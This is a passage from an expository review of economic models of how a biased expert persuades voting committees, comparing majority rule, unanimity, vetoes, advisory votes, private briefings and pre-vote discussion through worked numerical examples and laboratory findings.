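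Experimental evidence suggests that people may not find these better equilibria. In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017), members of laboratory committees received private signals, and all members saw a more accurate expert signal. Participants followed the expert signal too often, and the loss was greatest in large committees. This fits the prediction that a public report can overwhelm private knowledge. But the participants' interests did not conflict and the expert signal was not slanted, so the experiment does not test whether an expert would choose the reports that the model predicts.

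The value of a third or fifth member also depends on the expert being bound to a plan. Under partial clearance, the expert leaves 80 good products in the doubtful range, where a single member holds 8 of them. An unbound expert who could prove that a product was good would do so, because its release would then be certain. The doubtful range would then contain only bad products, and members would hold them all. The plan for F below 1 − p fails for the same reason. The wide report still works, because every good product in it already gets released and the expert cannot truthfully place a more harmful product in the favourable range. So if the expert is not bound but always has proof, the wide report is the most the expert can achieve against a committee of any size. In the example with F = 0.2, a single member would then be right at least 97.8% of the time, as often as three or five members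 facing a bound expert.

Another restriction is that each report must be a single range of harmfulness. The ranges do not overlap, so only one of them can contain both good and bad products. An expert might group products in other ways, for example by choosing a test that cannot distinguish some very harmful products from safe ones. A footnote in the 2015 version is a reminder to explain why the restriction does not matter, but the 2017 paper omits the explanation.

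Restricting the expert to ranges changes some of the results. Suppose F is 0.6 and p is 0.8. With ranges, the expert uses the wide report and the committee is right 85% of the time at every size. An expert who can group products freely can do better against a small committee by using one report after which 80% of products are good and another after which 20% are. Members all vote for release after the better report and vote by their signals after the worse one. A single member is right 80% of the time, and three are right 83.2% of the time. With five, the expert returns to the wide report and accuracy rises to 85%. So committee size can affect accuracy even when F is above one half. The limit of five members still holds, because the wide report remains the expert's best plan against five or more whenever F is below p.

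The expert must also know how precise the members' signals are. Suppose the expert prepares a wide report for p = 0.7, but p is really 0.75. Members with unfavourable signals will then vote to hold, so everyone votes by their signals. With F = 0.45, a committee of three releases only about 41% of products and is right about 90% of the time. A report designed for the correct p would have led it to release 60%. An expert who is unsure of p therefore has a reason to make the report more favourable than the model requires, by including fewer bad products. A higher release bar would also force the expert to include fewer bad products.

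Ghosh and colleagues assume that members do not talk before voting. They expect that if members shared their signals, larger committees would again do at least as well as smaller ones and the expert would do no harm. The first example supports this if the expert must use ranges. With F = 0.45 and p = 0.7, one member is right 80.7% of the time. Three members who honestly share their signals are right 86.1% of the time, because they hold a product with a favourable report if all three signals are unfavourable. Five are right 89.5% of the time.

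The expectation about size can fail if the expert can group products freely. Three members who share their signals no longer release everything in the wide report, so the expert gains more by using two reports, one after which 70% of products are good and one after which 30% are. The three members are then right only 78.4% of the time, which is no better than they would do without the expert and worse than a single member does with the expert. Discussion also doesn't always help when the expert must use ranges. In the example with F = 0.2 and p = 0.9, it makes the expert return to partial clearance, and the accuracy of three members falls slightly, from 97.8% to 97.5%. Honest sharing may be a reasonable assumption, at least in the laboratory. In the experiment in *Why Do Committees Work?*, members sent one another truthful messages before voting and decided better than theory predicted.

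Members in the model also receive their signals without effort. If gathering information takes effort, each member has less reason to do it in a larger committee, which is a different argument for keeping committees small. But making a committee too large may do little harm. Koriyama and Szentes (2007), in *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, find that the best committee size is limited in this case, but that any larger committee still does better than one with two fewer members than the best.

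## Voting rules, vetoes and advisory votes

In the last section, all members had the same release bar, so a report that persuaded one member with an unfavourable signal persuaded them all. When the bars differ, the voting rule determines whom the expert has to persuade. Suppose three members have bars of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 because they weigh false releases differently. F is 0.3, the members have no private signals, and the expert can design any test but must report the result. As with a single decision-maker, the chance of release is F divided by the bar the expert has to meet.

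| Votes needed for release | Bar the expert must reach | Products released | False releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
| Two (majority) | 0.7 | 43% | 13% |
| Three (unanimity) | 0.9 | 33% | 3% |

Under majority rule, the expert needs two votes, and the members with bars of 0.5 and 0.7 are the easiest to persuade. Evidence that persuades the member with the 0.7 bar also persuades the one with the 0.5 bar, so the expert has to reach 0.7. Under unanimity, or any other rule that gives the strictest member a veto, the expert has to reach 0.9.

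The committee releases every good product under all three rules, so a stricter rule only reduces the number of bad products released. Of 1,000 products, the committee releases 129 bad ones under majority rule and 33 under unanimity. Even the member with a bar of 0.5, who is willing to vote for release on much weaker evidence, is better off under unanimity.

That member could not get the same result by promising to be strict. If the expert ran a test after which release was right with probability 0.6, a member with a bar of 0.5 would prefer to release and would break the promise. Alonso and Câmara (2016) discuss this problem for whole committees in *Persuading Voters*. Members would do best to promise to reject anything that comes without a perfect test, but a majority would break that promise after seeing strong but imperfect evidence. A contract would do little to enforce the promise, because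 the outvoted minority would struggle to prove in court that a test had not been informative enough. A voting rule is easier to write into a contract.

### A different majority for each result

So far, the expert has had to persuade one fixed majority with one test result. Alonso and Câmara show that an expert can sometimes do better by persuading different majorities with different results.

In their example, members A, B and C vote by majority, and the truth is equally likely to be a, b or c. Release gives a member a payoff of 1.1 if the truth matches the member's own letter and −1 otherwise, while holding gives everyone 0. For instance, each member might run a division of a company, and the product might help one division and hurt the other two. Without evidence, each member expects release to be worth (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3, so all three vote to hold. If they knew the truth, the two members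 whom release would hurt would outvote the one it would help.

The expert can still get every product released. The test has three possible results, each ruling out one of the three letters. If the truth is a, for example, the result is "not b" or "not c" with equal probability. After "not c", A and B each have an even chance of being the winner, so each expects to gain (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05, and they outvote C. After "not b", A and C outvote B, and after "not a", B and C outvote A.

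Since the committee always releases, each member expects to lose 0.3. A member is in the majority two-thirds of the time, with an expected gain of 0.05, and loses 1 the rest of the time. All three would be better off if they could ignore the expert, but after each result two of them have good reason to vote for release. Under unanimity the expert could not get any release, because the three members' gains and losses always add up to −0.9 and so at least one member must expect to lose.

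The members in this example want different things even when they know the truth. Alonso and Câmara prove that the same problem can arise among members who would agree about every product if they knew the facts. Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 products are good, 40 are mildly harmful and 30 are very harmful, and that the members gain or lose the following amounts from a release.

| Member | Good | Mildly harmful | Very harmful |
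|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| B | +1 | −0.5 | −10 |
| C | +1 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

All three want to release only the good products, and all consider the very harmful ones the worst. But A objects to any harm, while B worries mainly about severe harm. C is lenient and will vote for release whenever A or B does, so under majority rule the expert needs to persuade only one of A and B each time.

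The expert's best test has two favourable results. One covers 20 good products and all 40 mildly harmful ones, which B just accepts because 20 × 1 = 40 × 0.5. The other covers the remaining 10 good products and 5 very harmful ones, which A just accepts because 10 × 1 = 5 × 2. The committee therefore releases 75 products. Only C gains from these releases, by 17.5. A and B each lose 40 in total, although both would have had 0 if the committee had heard no evidence and held everything.

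Under unanimity, each favourable result has to persuade both A and B. The expert's best test then passes the 30 good products and 20 mildly harmful ones. A breaks even, B gains 20 and C gains 25. The lenient member therefore does better under unanimity too, as in the example with the three bars.

Alonso and Câmara prove several general results along these lines:

- When release needs k votes out of n and k is less than n, at most k − 1 members can gain from the expert's test, compared with having no test. If k members gained, the expert could make the test slightly less informative, keep their votes and get more releases.
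- If a majority would hold without evidence, a majority is at least as well off under unanimity as under majority rule.
- If all members rank products in the same order and would agree about each one if they knew the truth, every member is at least as well off when the rule requires one more vote, all the way up to unanimity.

When members rank products in the same order but disagree about how good a product must be to release, a stricter rule can block releases that some of them want. For example, a member who would release mildly harmful products even knowing the truth loses from giving a veto to a member who would not. Alonso and Câmara find that each member of such a committee has a preferred number of required votes and is worse off the further the rule is above or below it. If a majority would release without any evidence, that majority may prefer to keep majority rule, because unanimity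 could make release too rare.

The results about stricter rules also hold in their model if the expert learns the truth before choosing the test. The expert doesn't always need a test, and could instead show the truth to an endorser whose preferences everyone knows and let the endorser advise the committee. The best endorser for the expert wants release less than the expert does but more than the members do. This endorser tells the members which of them should vote for release, which helps the expert as much as the best test would.

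### A single strict decider

In Alonso and Câmara's model, members know only what the expert shows them. If members can investigate for themselves, a veto might have a drawback, because they may leave the work to one another. Persico (2004) found that in committees without an expert, rules requiring large majorities are often a poor choice because they discourage members from gathering information. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) studies a committee that faces an expert and can also investigate.

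In Akkar's model, products are either good or bad, and members would agree if they knew which, but they have different release bars. The expert, who always wants release, first runs a public test, which can have any design and costs nothing. Each member can then investigate privately, and more informative investigations cost more. All members then vote at the same time. The voting rule can be almost anything, including rules that give some members more votes than others or settle some outcomes by lottery. The only substantial requirement is that some combination of votes makes release certain and another makes holding certain.

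Akkar proves that when the most demanding member decides alone, the chance of a false release, the chance of a false hold and every member's investigation costs are all at least as low as under any other arrangement.

Suppose one member decides alone, has a bar of 0.5, and finds it worth investigating whenever the probability that release is right lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The investigation moves the probability to either 0.8, where the member releases, or 0.2, where the member holds. Outside this range, further evidence is not worth gathering, so the member decides at once.

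With F at 0.3 and no expert, the member would investigate every product and release about 17 out of 100, including 3 bad ones, while about 17 good ones would be false holds. If the expert offers the test from the earlier example, which passes 60 products and raises their probability of being good to 0.5, the member would investigate all 60 and release half. The expert can do better with a test that raises the probability to 0.8, because the member then releases without investigating. That test passes 37.5 products out of 100, including all 30 good ones.

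The member never investigates, but being able to do so cuts false releases from 30 to 7.5. The most demanding member is therefore the one with the highest upper limit, which depends on both the bar and the cost of investigating. A member with a bar of 0.5 and an upper limit of 0.8 is more demanding than one with a bar of 0.7 who cannot investigate.

To follow the proof that no other arrangement does better, suppose the most demanding member has an upper limit of 0.9 and F is still 0.3.

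1. If this member decides alone, the expert runs a test that raises the probability to exactly 0.9 after a pass. The committee releases 33.3 products out of 100. These include all 30 good ones and 3.3 bad ones, and nobody investigates.
2. Under any other voting rule, the expert could run the same test. Consider a member who sees a pass and expects the others to vote for release without investigating. An investigation is worth most to members when their vote alone decides, and at 0.9 none of them would investigate even then. All of them would rather release than hold, so they all vote for release. The expert can therefore get at least 33.3 releases under any rule.
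3. Only 30 products are good. A rule that leads to at least 33.3 releases must let through at least 3.3 bad ones. It also cannot have fewer than zero false holds or cost the members less than nothing.

A different voting rule might get members to investigate more and catch more bad products. The expert prevents this by running the test from step 1, and would switch to another test only if it led to more releases. Since every good product already gets released, any extra releases must be of bad products.

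When no one investigates, requiring unanimity for release has the same effect as letting the strictest member decide alone, because the others vote for release whenever that member does. Bardhi and Guo (2018) found a similar result for experts who show all members the same evidence, though it can fail when members get separate briefings.

Akkar's argument has two weak points. First, step 2 requires each member to expect that the others will not investigate. Members who expect their colleagues to investigate may find it worthwhile too, because their own votes must then account for what the others might have found. Second, Akkar assumes that members settle on the equilibrium the expert likes best, in which nobody investigates, whereas Ghosh and colleagues assume that members settle on the one most likely to produce a correct decision. In other equilibria, a committee might catch more bad products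 than a sole decider would, but Akkar leaves open when such equilibria exist and how well they work.

The other weak point is that the expert must be able to run the test that barely persuades the most demanding member. Akkar gives an example where this fails. F is 0.5, two members have bars of 0.8 and 0.6, and neither finds investigating worthwhile. The expert has only two tests. One moves the probability that release is right to 0.8 or 0.2, and the other moves it to 0.6 or 0. The expert uses the first test if the stricter member decides and the second if the more lenient one does.

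| Sole decider | Releases per 100 | False releases | False holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Bar 0.6 | 83 | 33 | 0 |

The stricter member now makes some false holds, so neither arrangement is better on both kinds of error. Even so, both members would prefer the stricter one to decide. For the member with a bar of 0.6, a false release is one and a half times as bad as a false hold, so avoiding 23 false releases is worth more than avoiding 10 false holds.

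A veto does more damage when no available test can persuade the person who holds it. Suppose the expert's only test moved the probability that a product is good to either 0.7 or 0. The stricter member would hold back all 100 products, including the 50 good ones. The more lenient member would release about 71, of which 50 would be good, and would much prefer to decide alone. The case for a strict decider therefore depends on the expert being able to produce strong evidence and wanting to.

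### When members already have the evidence

Unanimity looks much worse in a classic model that has no expert. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies jurors who each have a private signal and must vote unanimously to convict. Conviction corresponds to release, and convicting an innocent defendant to a false release. The paper shows that unanimity can make juries likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

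This is because members take into account when their votes matter. Suppose three members have equal costs, F is 0.5 and signals are right with probability 0.7. Under unanimity, a member is pivotal only if the other two vote for release. If those two vote by their signals, both signals must be favourable. Even a member with an unfavourable signal should then think that release is right with probability 0.7, and should vote for it.

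But if every member always voted for release, the others' votes would carry no information, and a member with an unfavourable signal should vote to hold. In equilibrium, members with unfavourable signals vote for release just often enough that each is indifferent between release and holding when their own vote decides the outcome. They vote for release 31% of the time on a committee of three and 70% of the time on a committee of seven. The table shows the results for committees of different sizes.

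| Members | Bad products released under majority rule | Under unanimity if members vote by their signals | Under unanimity if they vote strategically | Good products held under unanimity if they vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 2.7% | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.2% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 0.02% | 19.2% | 48.3% |

If members voted according to their signals, unanimity would almost eliminate false releases but cause many more false holds. Strategic voting removes most of this protection. With five or more members, unanimity then leads to more false releases than majority rule does, and it still holds back almost half of the good products. As the committee grows, the share of bad products released rises towards 23% under unanimity and falls towards zero under majority rule.

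This result and the case for vetoes differ in where they assume the evidence comes from. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors already have all the evidence, divided among them, and the rule affects only how well their votes combine it. In Alonso and Câmara's model and in Akkar's, an expert produces the evidence and adapts it to the rule. A strict rule then leads the expert to produce better evidence, and members have no private information that the rule could waste. In the jury model, a majority of three is right more often than one member, so Akkar's single decider would be a poor choice there.

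Many committees have both kinds of evidence. If their members are also equally hard to persuade, as in Ghosh and colleagues' model, unanimity may make no difference. In the example with F = 0.45 and p = 0.7, the wide report already persuades all three members, so the expert has no reason to change it if the rule requires three votes instead of two. The committee is right 80.7% of the time under either rule. Unanimity gets more evidence from the expert only when some members are harder to persuade than others.

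The jury result also depends on how trials work and what kind of signals jurors receive. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds the possibility of a mistrial or of communication between jurors. Under certain general conditions, it is then rational for jurors to vote sincerely, and unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. Duggan and Martinelli (2001) showed that if some signals can be almost conclusive, even a strategic jury that must be unanimous will make hardly any errors once it is large enough. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's criticism applies to a setting where unanimity sets the wrong threshold. In the earlier three-member example, where F is only 0.2, requiring all three votes is the rule that lets members follow their signals.

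In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested whether people vote this way. They put participants in groups of three or six and gave them a decision like a jury's. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others needed every vote. They also varied whether members deliberated before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants whose own signal pointed to innocence voted to convict. This roughly matches Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, which predicts 31% in a group of three and 65% in a group of six when both mistakes are equally bad, F is 0.5 and signals are right 70% of the time.

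The model explained individual votes better than group decisions. This matters when choosing a rule because the case against unanimity is about group errors. The experiment also had no expert who could respond to a stricter rule with better evidence, so it cannot settle whether a veto helps when there is one.

### Votes that only advise

Some committees vote only to advise a decision-maker, who sees how each member voted and then does whatever seems best. *Voting to Persuade*, a 2022 working paper by Wong, Yang and Zhao, gives the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration as an example. No rule can fix in advance how many votes are enough, because the decision-maker will follow the votes only if they are convincing.

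*Voting to persuade* (the published version, Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2024) works out when advisory votes can have any influence. The committee members have private signals and a release bar of 0.5. The decision-maker has a higher bar and would hold if it received no advice. There is no separate expert, so the committee itself is the informed side that wants release more often.

Signals in this model can take any value, and higher ones are more favourable. Suppose F is 0.5, and signals average 1 for products that deserve release and −1 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1. A single adviser would vote for release after any signal above 0 and would be right 84% of the time. A vote for release would therefore persuade a decision-maker with a bar of up to 0.84. The table shows what happens with three advisers, depending on how many votes the decision-maker requires.

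| Votes the decision-maker waits for | Advisers vote for release if their signal is above | Highest bar at which the decision-maker will act |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Two of three | 0 | 0.84 |
| Three of three | −0.82 | 0.92 |

Suppose the decision-maker needs a probability of 90% to act. If the advisers expected two votes to be enough, two votes would raise the probability only to 84%, which is not enough. Three votes would raise it to over 99%, so the decision-maker would act only when all three agreed. Each adviser would then realise that their vote mattered only when both colleagues had voted for release, and would vote for it more readily, after any signal above −0.82. A unanimous vote would then raise the probability to 92%, which is still enough.

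If the decision-maker waits for more votes in favour before acting, the extra votes add evidence, but each vote is weaker evidence because advisers cast them more readily. Wong and colleagues show that the gain from extra votes is larger than the loss from weaker ones, under a condition on the signals that most common distributions satisfy. They conclude that votes can influence the decision if and only if there is an equilibrium in which the decision-maker acts only if the vote is unanimous. If a unanimous vote would not be convincing, no other way of counting or weighting the votes would work.

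Adding advisers makes a unanimous vote more persuasive. In the example, the highest bar at which the decision-maker will act is 0.84 with one adviser, 0.92 with three and 0.96 with seven. But if signals can be only moderately strong, a decision-maker with a high enough bar will ignore a committee of any size. If even the least favourable signal is only nine times as likely to come from a bad product as from a good one, this happens at any bar of 0.9 or more.

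Unanimity is the right test of whether votes can have any influence, but requiring it is not always the most accurate way to use them. If signal strength is limited, a decision-maker who requires unanimity keeps making errors however large the committee is. If the decision-maker's bar is below that limit, requiring slightly less than unanimity makes the errors disappear as the committee grows. There is always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores the votes.

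The importance of unanimity depends on advisers having finely graded evidence. It changes if, for example, five advisers each have a signal that is either favourable or unfavourable and is right 70% of the time. If they all follow the same voting plan, a decision-maker will act on three votes only if its bar is at most 0.70, and on four votes only if its bar is at most 0.80. A unanimous vote is less convincing than four votes out of five, and is enough only for a bar of up to 0.74. Requiring the fifth vote makes advisers with unfavourable signals more willing to vote for release, which more than offsets the support that the extra vote adds.

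With such signals, having advisers take different roles can also help. Gradwohl and Feddersen showed in 2018 that a committee of three can persuade a decision-maker with a bar of up to about 0.84 if one member always votes for release and the other two vote according to their signals. The decision-maker then ignores the first member and acts only if the other two agree. Even a much larger committee can never persuade a decision-maker who wants stronger evidence than two favourable signals.

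## Private briefings and discussion before the vote

In the models so far, the expert showed every member the same evidence. An expert can also brief members separately and tell them different things. This can lead to more releases than a presentation to everyone, but much of that increase may disappear if, before voting, members share what they were told or consider when their votes would change the outcome.

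### Reassuring only as many members as necessary

In the running example, F is 0.3 and the release bar is 0.5. Suppose that three members without private signals vote by majority. With a public presentation, an expert who is bound to a plan can get 60 of 100 products released, 30 of them bad. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) shows how private briefings can raise the number released to 75.

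If a product is good, the expert reassures all three members. For 45 of the 70 bad products (64%), the expert reassures two members chosen at random and warns the third. For the other 25, the expert warns all three. The expert therefore reassures each member about all 30 good products and, on average, 30 of the 45 bad ones. A reassured member who takes the briefing at face value thinks there is a 0.5 probability that release is right, and votes for it. All 30 good products and 45 of the bad ones then get at least two votes.

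The gain comes from not wasting reassurances. Each member will accept at most 30 false ones, so the expert has 90 to give out. A public presentation uses three on every bad product, although two votes are enough for release. Private briefings use only two, so the expert can get 45 bad products released instead of 30. If release needs k votes out of n and the bar is one half, the same reasoning gives

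chance of release = F × (n + k)/k, up to a maximum of 1.

For a five-member committee voting by majority, this is 80%. Under unanimity it is 60%, the same as with a public presentation, because the expert has to reassure every member.

The expert also has to coordinate the briefings. Suppose each member instead sees the result of a separate test that passes every good product and 3/7 of bad ones. Some bad products pass only one test, which is not enough for release, and others pass all three, which is one more than the expert needs. About 28 bad products get at least two passes, so the committee releases only 58 products.

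### What a pivotal member should conclude

The coordinated plan fails if members consider when their own votes would decide the outcome. A reassured member's vote is decisive only if the other two members split. This never happens with a good product, because the expert reassures all three members. It always happens when the expert has reassured two members about a bad product. A reassured member's vote can therefore change the outcome only when release is wrong, an effect economists call the swing voter's curse, so that member should vote to hold.

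Kerman and colleagues consider two ways to repair the plan. In one, the expert also reassures exactly two members about each good product, so that being pivotal no longer shows that a product is bad. But each member then hears reassurance about only 20 good products and accepts only 20 false reassurances, so the total returns to 60 releases.

The expert could instead reassure one more member than necessary, so that no single vote can change the outcome. With three members, this is the same as a public presentation. With five, the expert reassures four about some of the bad products and gets 67.5 releases per 100. *Persuading sincere and strategic voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2024), the published version, confirms that no member is ever pivotal in the expert's best plan under which members can rationally take their briefings at face value.

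This second repair is fragile, because members follow their briefings only if they are sure that their votes don't matter. Suppose each of the five members votes the wrong way by accident 5% of the time. A reassured member is pivotal after one accident if the product is bad, but only after two if it is good, so such a member should put the chance that release is right at about 10%. A public presentation does not have this problem, because accidents are equally likely to make a member pivotal whether the product is good or bad.

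It is unclear how many members reason this way. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) notes that most research finds some strategic voting, but that the large majority of voters are not strategic. Members of a small committee have more reason to think about their colleagues' votes, and many participants in Guarnaschelli and colleagues' jury experiment seem to have done so.

### Private briefings that still work

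*Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) proves that if members vote strategically, independent private test results never get the expert more releases than a public presentation. In the running example, private tests can match the public presentation if one member always votes to hold and each of the other two sees a test that passes 65% of bad products. Then 43% of bad products pass both tests, and the committee releases 60 products in all. But the members might instead settle on an equilibrium in which everyone votes to hold.

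Requiring several public tests doesn't help members either. If the expert has to run three, Wang's results imply that 75% of bad products will pass each test and 43% will pass all three, the same share that would pass a single, stricter test. Wang also finds that members do at least as well on average with independent private results as with a public presentation if the bar of the last member whose vote the expert needs is no higher than the average bar of the others.

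Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, prove that under any rule short of unanimity, an expert who can coordinate briefings freely can make release almost certain. Their method, adapted to the three-member example, works as follows for 1,000 products.

| Products | Members the expert advises to vote for release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 297 good | All three | Release |
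| 3 good | Two | Release |
| 697 bad | All three | Release |
| 3 bad | One | Hold |

The committee releases 997 products, 697 of them bad. A member who is advised to release gives the product only about a 30% chance of being good, and would hold if deciding alone. But this member's vote matters only if the expert gave the same advice to exactly one of the other two members, which happens only with good products, so the member should follow the advice. A member who is advised to hold should also follow the advice, because that member's vote matters only for bad products.

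This plan depends on members voting for release even in the many cases where their votes don't change the outcome. In the example, a member's vote is decisive in only 2 of the 997 cases in which the expert advises release. If voting for release has even a small personal downside, such as blame if something goes wrong, the member may prefer to hold. A downside greater than about 0.2% of the harm from a false hold would be enough.

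*Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies committees whose members face such costs. Private briefings still lead to more releases than a public presentation, because the expert can exploit differences in the costs. Members with lower costs vote for release more often when release is wrong. A 2018 version of the paper adds that release cannot be certain if no member would vote for it alone without being persuaded.

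*Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, describes another way to deal with pivotal reasoning. The expert forms different majorities for different products, and members can't tell which majority they are in. An example based on one in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) illustrates this when members want different things. Seven members vote by majority. One always votes for release, and the other six form three pairs. Each product suits exactly one pair, with each pair equally likely, and each of the six members wants release only if the product is at least two-thirds likely to suit that member.

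A public presentation can never get a product released, because at most one pair can think the product is at least two-thirds likely to suit them. That gives only three votes, and release needs four. In private, the expert can reassure both members of the pair the product suits, plus one of the other four members chosen at random. Of 120 products, each member is then reassured about the 40 that suit them and 20 that do not, so a product they are reassured about is exactly two-thirds likely to suit them. Every product gets exactly four votes, so reassured members are always pivotal and learn nothing more about the product from that fact.

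Private briefings could even change the result of a large election. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study voters who have private signals and whose bars vary widely, whereas all members in Ghosh and colleagues' model have the same bar. A public message does not change the outcome of a large election of this kind, because some voters will always be close enough to their bars to vote by their own signals. Private messages have no effect either if they are independent of one another.

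But by coordinating the messages, the expert can bring about any outcome, including the opposite of what informed voters would choose. The expert usually tells every voter the truth, but occasionally sends almost everyone an empty message and tells a few voters the opposite of the truth. In the equilibrium that Heese and Lauermann construct, the vote is closer when most messages are empty. Voters who assume their vote is decisive therefore conclude that any non-empty message they received is probably false, and they vote against it. Since most of these messages are true, the wrong side usually wins.

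Heese and Lauermann report that private briefings can be quite effective even with relatively few voters, or when many voters take their messages at face value. The expert also doesn't need to know how high each voter's bar is or how good their signals are. The result shows that an equilibrium exists in which the briefings work, but voters might not settle on it.

### Convincing one member first

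Bardhi and Guo find that when the vote must be unanimous, it makes no difference whether briefings are public or private, or in what order the expert approaches the members. Either way, each member votes as if all the others have already agreed.

This can help an expert if one member's approval is good evidence for another. Bardhi and Guo describe a model by Caillaud and Tirole (2007) in which members must spend effort to examine the expert's evidence. For example, suppose two department heads, A and B, must both approve a product. It helps A's department in 36 cases out of 100. It helps B's department in 27 of those 36 cases and in none of the others. Each head gains 1 if the product helps their department and loses 1 if it does not. Examining the evidence lowers a head's payoff by 0.3 and shows only whether the product helps that head's own department.

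If B decided alone, examining the evidence would bring an expected gain of 0.27 at a cost of 0.3, so B would hold the product without looking. A's expected gain is 0.36, so A would examine the evidence. Once A has approved a product, it helps B's department with probability 0.75. B then expects to gain 0.5 by approving without looking and only 0.45 by examining the evidence first. The expert therefore gets 36 products released by giving A the evidence, whereas B alone would have released none. B benefits too, because most of the products A approves are good for both departments.

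In Bardhi and Guo's model, examining evidence takes no effort and the expert decides how precise it will be. Adding a member then never helps the expert if approval must be unanimous. But if each member sees evidence only about their own concern, the expert may still use one member's approval to persuade another. The expert gives the most demanding members the best evidence, sometimes revealing everything about their concerns. The most lenient members then approve without learning anything from the expert, because they trust the stricter members' judgement.

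Limiting each member's evidence in this way also protects committees that do not require unanimity. The expert can no longer make release certain, and Bardhi and Guo prove that every member is better off than when the expert can base each briefing on all the members' concerns.

### Comparing notes

Members who share a release bar can defeat many of the expert's private plans by comparing their briefings. In the first example, the expert warns at least one member about each bad product, so members who honestly compare briefings will release only the 30 good products. In the plan that gets 997 products released, members who compared briefings would see that a product has about a 30% chance of being good when the expert advises everyone to release it. They would release only the three good products on which the expert gave mixed advice.

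An expert who expected such a discussion would choose a different plan. If members always pool everything they hear, separate briefings have the same effect as a public presentation, and the expert can get at most 60 of 100 products released. Discussion then reduces false releases from 45 to 30 if members would otherwise have taken their private briefings at face value.

Pooling also helps members who have private signals. In the last section's jury example, seven members who vote strategically under unanimity are wrong about a third of the time. If they first share their signals honestly, they all want the same outcome and vote alike, and the error rate falls to 12.6%. Gerardi and Yariv (2007) showed that public discussion gives a set of voting rules the same equilibria, as Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016) explain in *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*. Members can combine their information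 during the discussion instead of through the vote.

Honest discussion is easiest when members would agree after hearing everything. Bardhi and Guo take this condition from Coughlan (2000) and from Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006). The condition can fail even if all members would agree if they knew the truth. Suppose A and B have bars of 0.5, C has a bar of 0.8, each member has a signal with p = 0.7, and F is 0.5. If two of the three signals are favourable, release is right with probability 0.7, so A and B want release but C does not.

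C therefore has a reason to lie. C's signal affects what A and B want only if their own signals disagree. In that case, an honest report of a favourable signal would lead them to release when C would rather hold, so C would always claim an unfavourable signal. A and B would learn to ignore C, and with only two signals the committee is right 70% of the time instead of 78.4%.

A public report from the expert can change whether honest discussion is possible. The table shows the probability that release is right after members pool their signals, for different shared starting probabilities.

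| Favourable signals out of three | Starting from 50% | Starting from 65% | Starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 1 | 30% | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 70% | 81% | 88% |
| 3 | 93% | 96% | 97% |

If the expert's report raises the shared probability to 65%, all three members want to release after two favourable signals and to hold after one, so C no longer has a reason to lie. But if the report raises it to 75%, they disagree again, this time about what to do after one favourable signal. More favourable evidence from the expert can therefore make the discussion less honest.

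Even when members would agree after pooling their information, they might not listen to one another. Bardhi and Guo point out that if the expert's plan would have worked without discussion, there is always an equilibrium in which members ignore the discussion and follow their private briefings. The expert prefers this equilibrium. Buechel and Mechtenberg report that Goeree and Yariv (2011) ran laboratory experiments without a biased expert and found that public discussion improved the use of information under general conditions.

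### When a few voices carry too many votes

Members may also talk in private, and some may have more listeners than others. Buechel and Mechtenberg study committees in which everyone wants the right decision but only some members have signals. These informed members can recommend a vote to the uninformed members who listen to them. Everyone can then vote or abstain.

Suppose five of nine members have signals with p = 0.7 and the other four have none. The table shows what happens if uninformed members follow the recommendations they hear.

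| Whom the four uninformed members follow | Votes controlled by each informed member | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so they abstain | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 83.7% |
| Four different informed members | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 83.7% |
| Two informed members, with two followers each | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 81.9% |
| One informed member | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 70.0% |

In the second case, any three informed members still control a majority, so recommendations do no harm. In the third, the two leaders can outvote the other three informed members, although three signals are better evidence than two. In the last, the leader decides alone and the other four signals have no effect. The recommendations are honest in every case, and the losses come only from giving some signals too much weight. Buechel and Mechtenberg prove that honest recommendations do no harm if all informed members have equal voting power, measured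 by how often each can change the result.

Followers would avoid the worst case if they considered when their votes would change the outcome. With a single leader, a follower's vote matters only if all four other informed members disagree with the leader. The leader's recommendation is then right only 7% of the time, so the follower should not vote for it. This reasoning does not prevent the smaller loss with two leaders. In that case, a follower's vote matters only when three of the five signals support the recommendation, so following it is rational.

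Buechel and Mechtenberg tested the theory in two laboratory experiments. Uninformed participants abstained more often when the person they listened to had too large an audience, but not often enough to prevent worse decisions. Informed participants usually passed on what they knew, but were more reluctant when they had too much influence and were unsure of their information. Decisions still got worse as the network became more unbalanced. In earlier experiments by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), which did not include recommendations, uninformed participants largely behaved as theory predicts, abstaining and leaving the decision to those who knew more.

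## When members rely on the same evidence

In Buechel and Mechtenberg's committees, some signals counted too heavily because members followed one another's recommendations. Members who never speak to one another can also vote too much alike if they all read the same file.

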